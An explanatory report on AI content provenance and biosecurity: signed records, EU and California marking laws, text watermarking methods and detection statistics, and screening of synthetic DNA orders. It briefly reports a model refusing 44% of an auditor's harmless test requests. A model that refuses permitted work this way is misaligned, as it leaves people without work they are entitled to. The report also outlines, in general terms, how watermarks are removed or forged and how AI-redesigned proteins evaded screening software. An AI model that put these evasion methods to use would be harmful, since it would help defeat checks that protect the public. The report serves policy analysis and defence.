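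Some failures came from incompatibilities between systems, which engineers can fix. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's records but not Google's, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, because Meta had marked them with a different kind of metadata.

The tests were also easier for the platforms than a real deception would be. The journalists used well-known AI tools and did not report trying to hide the files' origin. A fraudster could choose a tool that adds no record, or remove the record by taking a screenshot.

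### The law in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

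A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single technique currently achieves all four. The code therefore combines several kinds of mark. According to the picture-industry body CEPIC, IPTC reads the code as saying that providers should use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprints or logs optional. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* says a single mark is enough for free-form text that can't carry metadata. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has announced how it will mark Claude's text.

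The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods satisfy the law. But there are no widely accepted tests of how well a mark works, so providers will at first rely largely on their own tests, and outside checks would be valuable. Under the code, providers should also make detection tools available. In August 2026 Indicator found such tools for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them. Older systems still had almost four months to comply then.

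California's AI Transparency Act reaches further along the path from the AI tool to the viewer. As Young and colleagues described the law in January 2026, its duties begin in stages:

- From August 2026, AI providers must attach a hidden disclosure to their output, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool.
- From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in a recognised format, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures.
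- From January 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must give users the option of including provenance data.

The platform duty directly addresses the failures the journalists found, whereas the EU code only encourages platforms to preserve disclosures. But California requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, and Young and colleagues say no present method achieves this against a sophisticated attacker. They also warn that, under this wording, platforms may display older, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

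### Fraud, impersonation and tampered software

Neither law will make a determined criminal mark a fake, because someone who runs an altered open-weight model can switch the marking off. Signed records are more useful to honest people who need to show that something is genuine. An insurer could accept damage photographs only from an app that signs them, and a bank could sign its video announcements so that customers can recognise an imitation. This makes some kinds of fraud and impersonation harder if the recipient insists on the record, but it does little for someone who receives a convincing telephone call.

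Signed records protect software best. If an attacker alters an update after the publisher has signed it, even using a very capable AI model, the customer's computer can detect the change and reject the file. The attacker then has to compromise the publisher, steal its key or persuade the customer to ignore the warning. For biological attacks, signed media and software matter much less than the provenance of DNA sequences.

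A missing record is weak evidence of forgery as long as most genuine files lack one too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 pictures are fakes and none of the fakes has a record. If only 5% of the 900 genuine pictures have one, the other 855 don't. Fakes then make up 10.5% of the pictures without a record, barely more than their 10% share of all the pictures. If 95% of the genuine pictures had records, fakes would make up 69% of the pictures without one.

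Even at 69%, nearly a third of the pictures without records would be genuine. They might include evidence of human rights abuses from witnesses whose phones can't sign pictures. But if customers know that a company signs every software update, their computers can safely refuse any that arrive without a signature.

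## Watermarks in AI-generated text and images

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words themselves, so it can stay with the text when someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email and leaves any signed record behind. The developer's software adds the pattern while the model writes, and someone with the right key or detector can look for it later. Image watermarks work similarly, with the pattern in the pixels.

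### How a secret key can settle word choices

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", after which "grey" and "overcast" are both likely and "sugary" is not. If the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, the software normally uses a random number to choose between them.

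A language model normally uses a random number to choose each word. To watermark the text, a developer can instead calculate that number from a secret key and the last few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation for every word of a finished text and count how many words agree with it. Some will agree by chance, but over hundreds of words, a count far above chance is very unlikely unless the key was used.

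*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the previous token determines a random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The simplest version forbids red tokens, which can stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". A softer version makes green tokens more likely, at a typical setting by multiplying their weight by about 7.4 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If "grey" (60%) is green and "overcast" (40%) is red, the probability of "grey" rises to 92%. If the colours are swapped, it falls to 17%. A nearly certain word stays likely even when it is red, falling from 99% to 93%.

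The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed another method in 2022. The software uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" has 0.4. If their *r* values are 0.5 and 0.7, the results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "overcast". Over many keys, it still picks "grey" exactly 60% of the time. The detector checks whether the words in a text have unusually high values of *r*, which would average 0.5 in unmarked text.

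*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them. In each round, a keyed function gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random, and the final winner is added to the text. To detect the watermark, the software averages the scores of the tokens in a text. The average should be about one half if there is no watermark.

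The effect on "grey" shows which methods alter the model's probabilities. These figures hold if each candidate is equally likely to be green or red, or to score 0 or 1.

| Method | Chance of "grey" when the key favours it | When the key favours "overcast" | Average over many keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft green list | 92% | 17% | 57% |
| Aaronson's method | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| One tournament round, two competitors | 84% | 36% | 60% |
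| One tournament round, three competitors | 94% | 22% | 59% |

The green list changes each word's average probability. Tournaments with two competitors per match preserve it, while tournaments with more competitors change it but produce a stronger watermark. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) confirms that Aaronson's method samples exactly from the model's own distribution.

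That average is over many keys, but a developer may use the same key for a long time. With a fixed key, the watermark favours the same candidates each time the same few words precede them. SynthID-Text can limit the resulting repetition by marking only the first choice that follows a given run of words.

Google tested the effect on quality by comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. Among users who rated an answer, the share of approving ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant. In a separate test with 3,000 questions, raters had no significant preference either. Google ran these tests on its own product, but the results are consistent with the mathematics. Alexander Cui of GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, disagrees, saying in Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* that marking slightly lowers quality. His objection is stronger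 against the green list, which does change the average probabilities.

### How much text a detector needs

For the green-list method, the detector calculates

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens checked, *g* is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γ*T* green tokens, so the top of the fraction is the excess over chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. A high z therefore means that chance is a poor explanation for the excess.

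Suppose γ is 0.5 and each word is one token. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2. In a 40-word message with the same share of green words (26), z is only 1.9. Unmarked text has a z above 4 about three times in 100,000, but above 1.9 about three times in 100. A text with 65% of its words green needs 178 words to reach a z of 4.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked 200-token texts at a threshold of 4. With a weaker preference for green tokens, they detected 76.7%. Most of the missed texts left little choice of words, such as passages the model had memorised or sports reports full of dates and scores. Repeated phrases could also push a human text over the threshold, because the same pair of words always gets the same colour. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair only once.

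Even a good detector can produce many false alarms if few texts are watermarked. Suppose 1% of a million texts are watermarked, and a detector finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 watermarked texts and wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000, so only about 48% of its alarms are right.

If the false alarm rate were 3 in 100,000 and the detector still found 90% of watermarked messages, it would wrongly flag about 30 messages, and 99.7% of its alarms would be correct. A threshold this strict is practical for long texts, but the detector would miss most watermarks in short messages.

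### What developers mark

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, which it adopted to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Users cannot turn the watermark off, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. All of them except Opus 3 also watermark text when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses words.

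The European code of practice does not require a watermark on texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that marking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* attributes the exemption to the weak signal in short texts. The two reasons are compatible, since a developer could strengthen the signal in a short text only by interfering more with each word.

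Anthropic describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have processed a text. Claude's translation of a person's article carries the mark because Claude chooses every word of the translation. If Claude corrects only the article's punctuation, it may change too little for the mark to be detected. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, someone may have edited it heavily, or another company's model may have written it.

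Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, and OpenAI has promised to extend its provenance signals to text, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). Developers use different keys, so someone checking a suspicious text may have to try several detectors. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, independently of one another, 4.9% of human texts will be flagged by at least one detector.

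The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026. Google designed the watermark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, so it can remain in a picture after a screenshot has removed the signed Content Credentials. An image has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph does, because small changes to millions of pixel values are invisible. But an image watermark is only evidence that a particular system made or altered the picture.

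### Checking a mark without the key

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups can apply to use it, as can selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. Everyone else has to trust Anthropic's claim that the watermark is present and works. *Watermarks Without Verification* argues that users can rationally assume the worst when no independent party can check a provider's claims.

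An auditor without the key can look for the watermark's side effects. If a fixed key makes certain words more likely after a given run of text, changing that run should shift the model's choices in the same way across many sentences. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) developed tests based on this idea, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied one of them to Claude. In this test, a model completes a sentence with one of four words, and the auditor varies the digits just before the choice.

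The test found no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that this model marks its text. Experiments on an open-weight model suggested one possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked if the same preceding words have already occurred. If the software also counts occurrences in the user's prompt, a model that copies digits from the prompt makes its next choice without a mark, and this is the choice that the test measures. Desyatirikov could not establish whether Claude's software works this way.

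He then redesigned the test so that the model had to put together a long number itself. Changing the number's last digit now moved the average share of Fable's most common word by up to 57 percentage points. The shifts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as marked, were 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open-weight model without a watermark also showed a shift of 59 points, so a large shift alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

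In November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked, Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points and closely matched Fable's pattern, without any refusals. This comparison is more convincing because the model's name and the prompts had stayed the same. However, Haiku 4.5 barely changed, and Anthropic's caveat about altered settings does not explain this, since the test used the default ones.

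Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's result. An auditor inside Anthropic could settle the matter much faster by reading the software that selects the words and running the detector on its output.

### Editing, translation and forged marks

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that, under the strictest green-list method, a text of 1,000 green tokens would still have a z of 6.3 after an editor who knew the lists made the 200 most damaging changes possible. They estimate that removing the mark from a long text would require changing about a quarter of it. Softer marks start with a smaller margin. In the 200-word example, losing two of the 130 green words lowers z to just below 4.

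Paraphrasing can change far more words than ordinary editing, but earlier experiments gave mixed results because the paraphrases often left phrases intact or reduced the text's quality. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) reports that repeated small substitutions reduced the average detection z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version that uses the same list throughout, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities.

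GPT-4 rated the altered texts nearly as good as the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered version). These averages exclude texts from which the researchers failed to remove the watermark. The experiments used a small model from 2023 and did not test SynthID-Text.

Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and warns that paraphrasing or translation can make it undetectable. It gives no error rates for any of these changes. Cui told Tom's Guide that the mark generally does not survive when another model rewrites Claude's answer. This can happen without any intent to deceive, such as when an office worker drafts a letter with one chatbot and polishes it with another.

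Attackers can also forge watermarks. United Nations University describes ETH Zurich research in which an attacker learned enough from a watermarked model's answers to add a false watermark to human text or remove a real one. The attack worked more than 80% of the time and cost less than $50. It targeted earlier watermarks, so the figures do not show how easily someone could forge Claude's.

A forged watermark could discredit a genuine document. For example, if a hospital warned its staff about a cyber attack, an attacker could circulate a watermarked copy to suggest that the warning was an AI-generated hoax. A watermark in a threatening letter is also weak evidence against someone who happens to have a Claude account.

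Developers have to balance a watermark's resistance to forgery against its resistance to editing. If the green list depends on more of the preceding tokens, the pattern is harder for outsiders to learn, but changing one word disrupts the watermark in more of the words that follow. A public detector would let anyone check a suspicious message, but it would also let a forger check each attempt.

### Whether any watermark can resist removal

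Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives specified changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. A strong watermark would survive anything an attacker with realistic computing power could do without seriously reducing quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two conditions hold:

- The attacker can tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
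- The attacker can make small random changes that sometimes preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from the original to any other good answer.

The proof assumes that a useful detector must rarely flag unmarked text, so only a small share of all possible good answers can count as marked. The attacker begins with a marked answer, makes random changes and keeps only those that do not reduce its quality. After enough changes, the result barely depends on the starting point, so it is no more likely to appear marked than any other good answer. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked answers, the attacker escapes detection about 99% of the time.

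The attacker does not need the key or even to know which watermark the developer used. The new answer also does not have to mean the same as the old one. If the task was to write an essay, any essay that would earn the same grade will do, and a fraudster may be satisfied with any equally convincing message.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that an attacker who paraphrased with a weaker model would lose quality, and that one with an equally strong model would have no reason to use the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues respond that a weaker model can suggest the small changes, even if most of its suggestions fail, as long as the attacker can recognise the good ones. They also argue that judging an answer is usually easier than writing it, so both suggesting changes and recognising good ones should become easier as models improve.

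The second condition is more doubtful. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the theorem, restates it as a requirement that the random changes eventually settle into a single long-run distribution of answers. The proof assumes this, but cannot show how closely real editing tools come to it or how many changes they would need. If small edits kept returning to the same few versions of a text, traces of the watermark could remain. The condition also fails when a question has only one correct answer, but such a question leaves no room for a watermark anyway.

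In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept that strong watermarks are impossible against an attacker who adapts, and propose that providers certify narrower claims. Their scheme has a certificate before a system goes on the market, signed reports from the detector and recalibration afterwards. An auditor could test, for example, whether a mark survives random changes to 10% of the words in a 500-word news article, but not whether it is simply "robust". This seems the right response to the impossibility theorem, because weak marks still have uses. Zhang and colleagues mention keeping AI text out of training data and making misinformation more expensive to produce.

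The theorem also covers images, and the same method removed two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. Surviving screenshots and compression therefore doesn't show that a watermark can withstand a deliberate attack.

### Detectors that work without a key

Companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks sell detectors that look for differences between human and AI writing. One sign is vocabulary, such as frequent use of "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. These detectors need no cooperation from the model's developer, so they can examine text from an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

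The error rates of keyless detectors are harder to know. Dathathri and colleagues report that these detectors do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. As models come to write more like people, the differences between human and AI text may shrink, and the companies will need to keep retraining their detectors. With a watermark, the false alarm rate comes from the randomness of the key, so a person's style should make little difference, provided the detector handles repeated phrases correctly.

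A bank that used a keyless detector to block emails might turn away genuine customers who write in a second language. A watermark detector would be less likely to make that mistake, but it would miss every message from an unmarked model. Using both would cover more cases, though the bank would have to decide what to do when they disagreed.

A developer could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the collection for a match. This could work on text that is too predictable to carry a watermark, but it requires the developer to store every user's conversations.

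### Phishing, attack code and biological advice

Phishing messages are often too short for a watermark to be useful. A z of 1.9 from a 40-word message is weak evidence, and the European code does not require a mark on texts of that length. A mail provider could combine messages it believes belong to the same campaign. Five different 40-word messages, each with 65% of its words green, would together give a z of 4.2, the same as a single 200-word text. But near-identical copies would add little, because repeated phrases count only once.

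A detected mark is also poor evidence of fraud. Many businesses use AI to write ordinary emails, so nearly all of the 10,000 marked messages in the earlier example could be legitimate, and blocking them would mainly affect honest senders. A company that wanted to screen its incoming mail for Claude's mark also does not clearly belong to any of the groups that can currently use the detector.

Attack code offers fewer free choices than prose because one wrong term can break a program. Suppose only 100 of a program's 1,000 tokens are free choices. If 80 of those are green, and half of the other 900 are green by chance, the total is 530. That gives a z of 1.9, no better than the 40-word message. Comments give the model more freedom, but an attacker can delete them without affecting how the program runs. Even a clear mark would not stop the attack unless security software on the target checked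 for it.

As with signed records, a criminal who runs an open-weight model or stolen weights can turn off the watermarking. Watermarks therefore mainly cover people who use a developer's own service and don't try to hide that they used it. This group includes careless criminals but few determined ones.

Like most signed records, a watermark does not identify the person responsible. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses the term "zero-bit" for the green-list method, which shows only whether a mark is present. Police who found a mark in an extortion letter would still need the developer's account records to trace the sender.

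Watermarks offer almost no protection against biological attacks. Someone who asks a model for help with a dangerous experiment can follow the answer in private and has no reason to show it to anyone who could check it for a watermark.

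## Screening DNA orders and restricting biological AI tools

A digital design for a dangerous protein or virus can't do anything until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA, often by ordering it from a company that makes genetic material. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this step as the natural place for a safeguard between design and use. Malicious software has no equivalent step, because a computer can run it as soon as someone writes it.

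Screening DNA orders does not cover every route to a weapon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Screening mainly hinders people who need a commercial supplier, and a state programme with its own equipment may not need one.

### How a supplier screens an order

Many of the largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. A university laboratory might, for example, order part of a gene from a regulated pathogen for vaccine research.

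The supplier checks that the customer's laboratory exists, that the person ordering works there and that the work is plausible. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes US health department guidance that recommends verifying everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this is meant to be a rule-out test, which clears an order only if it can confidently be judged safe. In practice, the software flags an order whose closest match is a known sequence of concern. It would flag the vaccine laboratory's order, even though the research is legitimate.

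An employee reviews each flagged order. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the reviewer looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before the company decides whether to make the sequence. The supplier may ask for more documents and can refuse the sale.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order. If the same customer later places a more worrying order, staff can review the two together. Investigators could also search the records after an attack.

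Dangerous orders are rare, so almost all flags are false alarms. If 10 in every 100,000 orders were dangerous, and the software caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, staff would have to review about 1,010 orders to find the 10. Customer checks help staff decide which flags deserve more time. But a respectable customer can still order something dangerous, so these checks can't replace comparing sequences.

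### Why a redesigned protein can look unfamiliar

A gene specifies which amino acids a cell joins together, and in what order, to make a protein. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Chains with quite different amino acids can fold into similar shapes and do the same job.

Proteins that share a function in nature often have similar sequences because they evolved from a common ancestor. Screening software relies on this similarity. AI design tools can instead start from a shape and propose new sequences that should fold into it. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives the harmless example of esmGFP, an AI-designed fluorescent protein. Its sequence differs greatly from those of natural proteins, but laboratory tests confirmed that it glows.

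A toxin redesigned in this way might not resemble anything in the database closely enough for screening to flag it. It might also not work, because many changes to a protein's sequence stop it from folding or functioning properly. A computer prediction cannot show for certain whether a particular design works.

### What the software missed, and what the update fixed

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins could get past screening software that DNA suppliers use. They used freely available AI tools to create the variants, which numbered more than 75,000 according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

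The screening software could not detect the variants reliably, and thousands passed. Screening companies updated their products before the study appeared. After the updates, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants that the researchers considered most likely to have kept their function.

The researchers used predicted shapes to judge which variants were likely to function, and did not make or test the proteins. The remaining 3% is therefore a share of promising designs, not of working toxins. It is also not an attacker's chance of success. A customer who ordered ten such designs could expect the software to flag nine or ten of them, which would give a reviewer good reason to examine the whole order.

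Later laboratory work with harmless proteins was somewhat reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) report that the AI tools they used may not be able to change a protein's sequence enough to get past the updated software while preserving the protein's function. These results may not apply to every hazardous protein, but they address the main gap in the 2025 study.

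The 2026 paper examines whether four screening tools can recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments of their genes. Two tools did about as well on fragments as on complete sequences, down to roughly 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA). A third missed many hazardous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the last two did better.

A supplier's choice of software matters a good deal. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools still scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences, a tool that judged 90% of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that judged 75% of each correctly would score 0.5.

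The result is less reassuring than it seems because the researchers tested only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. It shows that the tools can often recognise fragments of proteins they already flag when whole, but it provides little evidence about the designs that escaped the updated software in 2025. Several of the researchers also work for screening companies or DNA suppliers. They know the tools well, but an independent test would be more convincing.

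Wittmann and colleagues expect sequence comparison to become less effective as design tools improve. Current AI models seem largely unable to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, but tools that could do so would defeat existing screening software. Screening would then need to predict what a sequence does. As of July 2026, no software that did this was ready for real orders.

*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a US standard was due to change on 13 October from screening DNA sequences by resemblance to screening them by function, but that the guidance suppliers needed had still not appeared by 2 October.

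Software can also screen an order as a whole. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* describes an algorithm from Ben-Gurion University that did this and flagged every disguised toxin sequence in its test data with no false alarms. The test used known toxins, so the result does not show how well the algorithm would handle new designs or the variety of real orders.

### Marking and logging designs

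A developer could make its design tool mark every sequence it generates. Researchers have put messages in DNA for years, and in 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute wrote its contributors' names into the genome of a synthetic bacterium. For AI designs, the mark could resemble a text watermark. DNA can encode most amino acids in several ways, so a tool could use a secret key to choose between them without changing the protein. FoldMark, a method proposed in 2024, puts the mark in the protein's structure and can include a code that identifies the user.

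These marks would have the same limits as text watermarks. A supplier that found one would know which tool had produced the design, but not whether the design was dangerous, and a missing mark would mean little. Laboratories routinely adjust DNA to suit the organism they work with, which could accidentally erase a mark.

A developer's log of each request and its result would be more informative. A reviewer with permission to search it might learn that an unfamiliar sequence came from a request to imitate a known toxin, which sequence comparison could miss. Wittmann and colleagues say that judging short, heavily altered sequences will probably require evidence from other orders and about the customer, and a design log could add to that evidence. But it would only cover tools that run on a developer's servers, and companies would worry about exposing unpublished drug designs.

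DNA suppliers can log what they make, whichever tool produced the design. David Baker and George Church proposed in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024) that suppliers deposit all synthesised sequences in repositories that investigators would search only in an emergency. More than two years later, the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know others can trace it. Its signatories include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

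Supplier logs seem the better investment. They could help trace an attack even if screening software hadn't flagged the order, because investigators could compare a sample from the outbreak with past orders. Such comparisons may become more important if AI can design agents that existing attribution methods can't trace, a possibility raised by a Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense event listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But a log prevents an attack only if it deters the attacker or someone notices a pattern in time.

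### Restricting design tools and their training data

Developers of biological design tools can also restrict access before anyone has a design to order. These tools are AI models trained mainly on protein, DNA or RNA data, unlike the general chatbots that might explain a laboratory procedure. Under managed access, the developer keeps a tool on its own servers or gives copies only to people it has vetted.

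Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. At launch in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. Many objected that they could not check or build on the published work. That November, the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights. Managed access can take several forms, but each makes it harder for other scientists to reproduce results.

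Restricting access also comes too late for tools that anyone can already download, such as those used to redesign the proteins in the 2025 screening study. It is most useful when a tool has a dangerous capability that freely available tools lack. The same approach works for hazardous data. Wittmann and colleagues withheld their detailed results, and researchers must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, to see them.

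Alternatively, a developer can release a tool openly but leave hazardous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so the model performs poorly on them. Training data matters because such models can now help design complete viruses. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

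Further training can partly undo the exclusion. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans restored some of its ability to make predictions about them, including viruses absent from the new training data. On one task relevant to misuse, the retrained model scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment does not show that the retrained model could design a dangerous virus.

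Removal lasted longer in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models were small by 2026 standards and could still use hazardous information that a user put in the prompt.

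The two studies measured different abilities in different kinds of model, so they do not give a general rate at which removed knowledge returns. For now, data removal is best seen as a way to raise the skill and effort needed for misuse. It protects least against a well-equipped team that has the missing data and experience training models.

### Which orders the law covers

The United States has the strongest rules of the three jurisdictions. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, NSTM-6, which replaced a weaker framework from 2024. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The requirements do not take full effect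 until October 2027.

To qualify, suppliers must:

- verify their customers;
- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software with simulated attacks, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers' own statements. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

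| | Status in late 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NSTM-6 | Issued; phased in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Loss of funding | Privately funded buyers |
| United Kingdom, screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None | Any supplier or buyer that ignores it |
| European Union, proposed Biotech Act | Under consideration; adoption expected in 2027 | Businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Everyone, until it becomes law |

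The British and European entries come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The EU proposal would cover more than the American policy because it does not depend on who funds the buyer. The proposal has not yet taken effect, and neither Britain nor the EU as a whole currently requires suppliers to screen orders.

Desktop synthesisers make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a much stronger control than checking the buyer once at the time of sale. But Gronvall notes that the policy applies only to new machines. 王 reports that the policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back.

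Desktop synthesisers also receive little attention outside government. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address parts of the private market. S. 3741 would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would check compliance with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A law would also be harder to reverse than executive policy. The legal basis of the 2024 framework came into question when President Trump withdrew the order behind it, and a later president could revise NSTM-6.

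### Cost, delay and partial coverage

Screening costs suppliers money and sales. In WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*, Gronvall says the cost of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a well-paid employee has to investigate each serious match. If each of the 1,010 flagged orders in the earlier example took half an hour, the supplier would need about 505 hours of expert time per 100,000 orders. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 55 hours, so better software could save more than lower wages would.

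Gammack concedes that screening also delays some orders, but still wants it to be compulsory. Under a voluntary system, a supplier that skips the checks can win the customers that careful companies delay or turn away. A rule that applies to every supplier removes that advantage. The delays still affect laboratories that study regulated pathogens the most, because their legitimate orders will keep triggering reviews. Regulators could reduce these delays by letting a laboratory prove its identity and purpose once and reuse the result with several suppliers.

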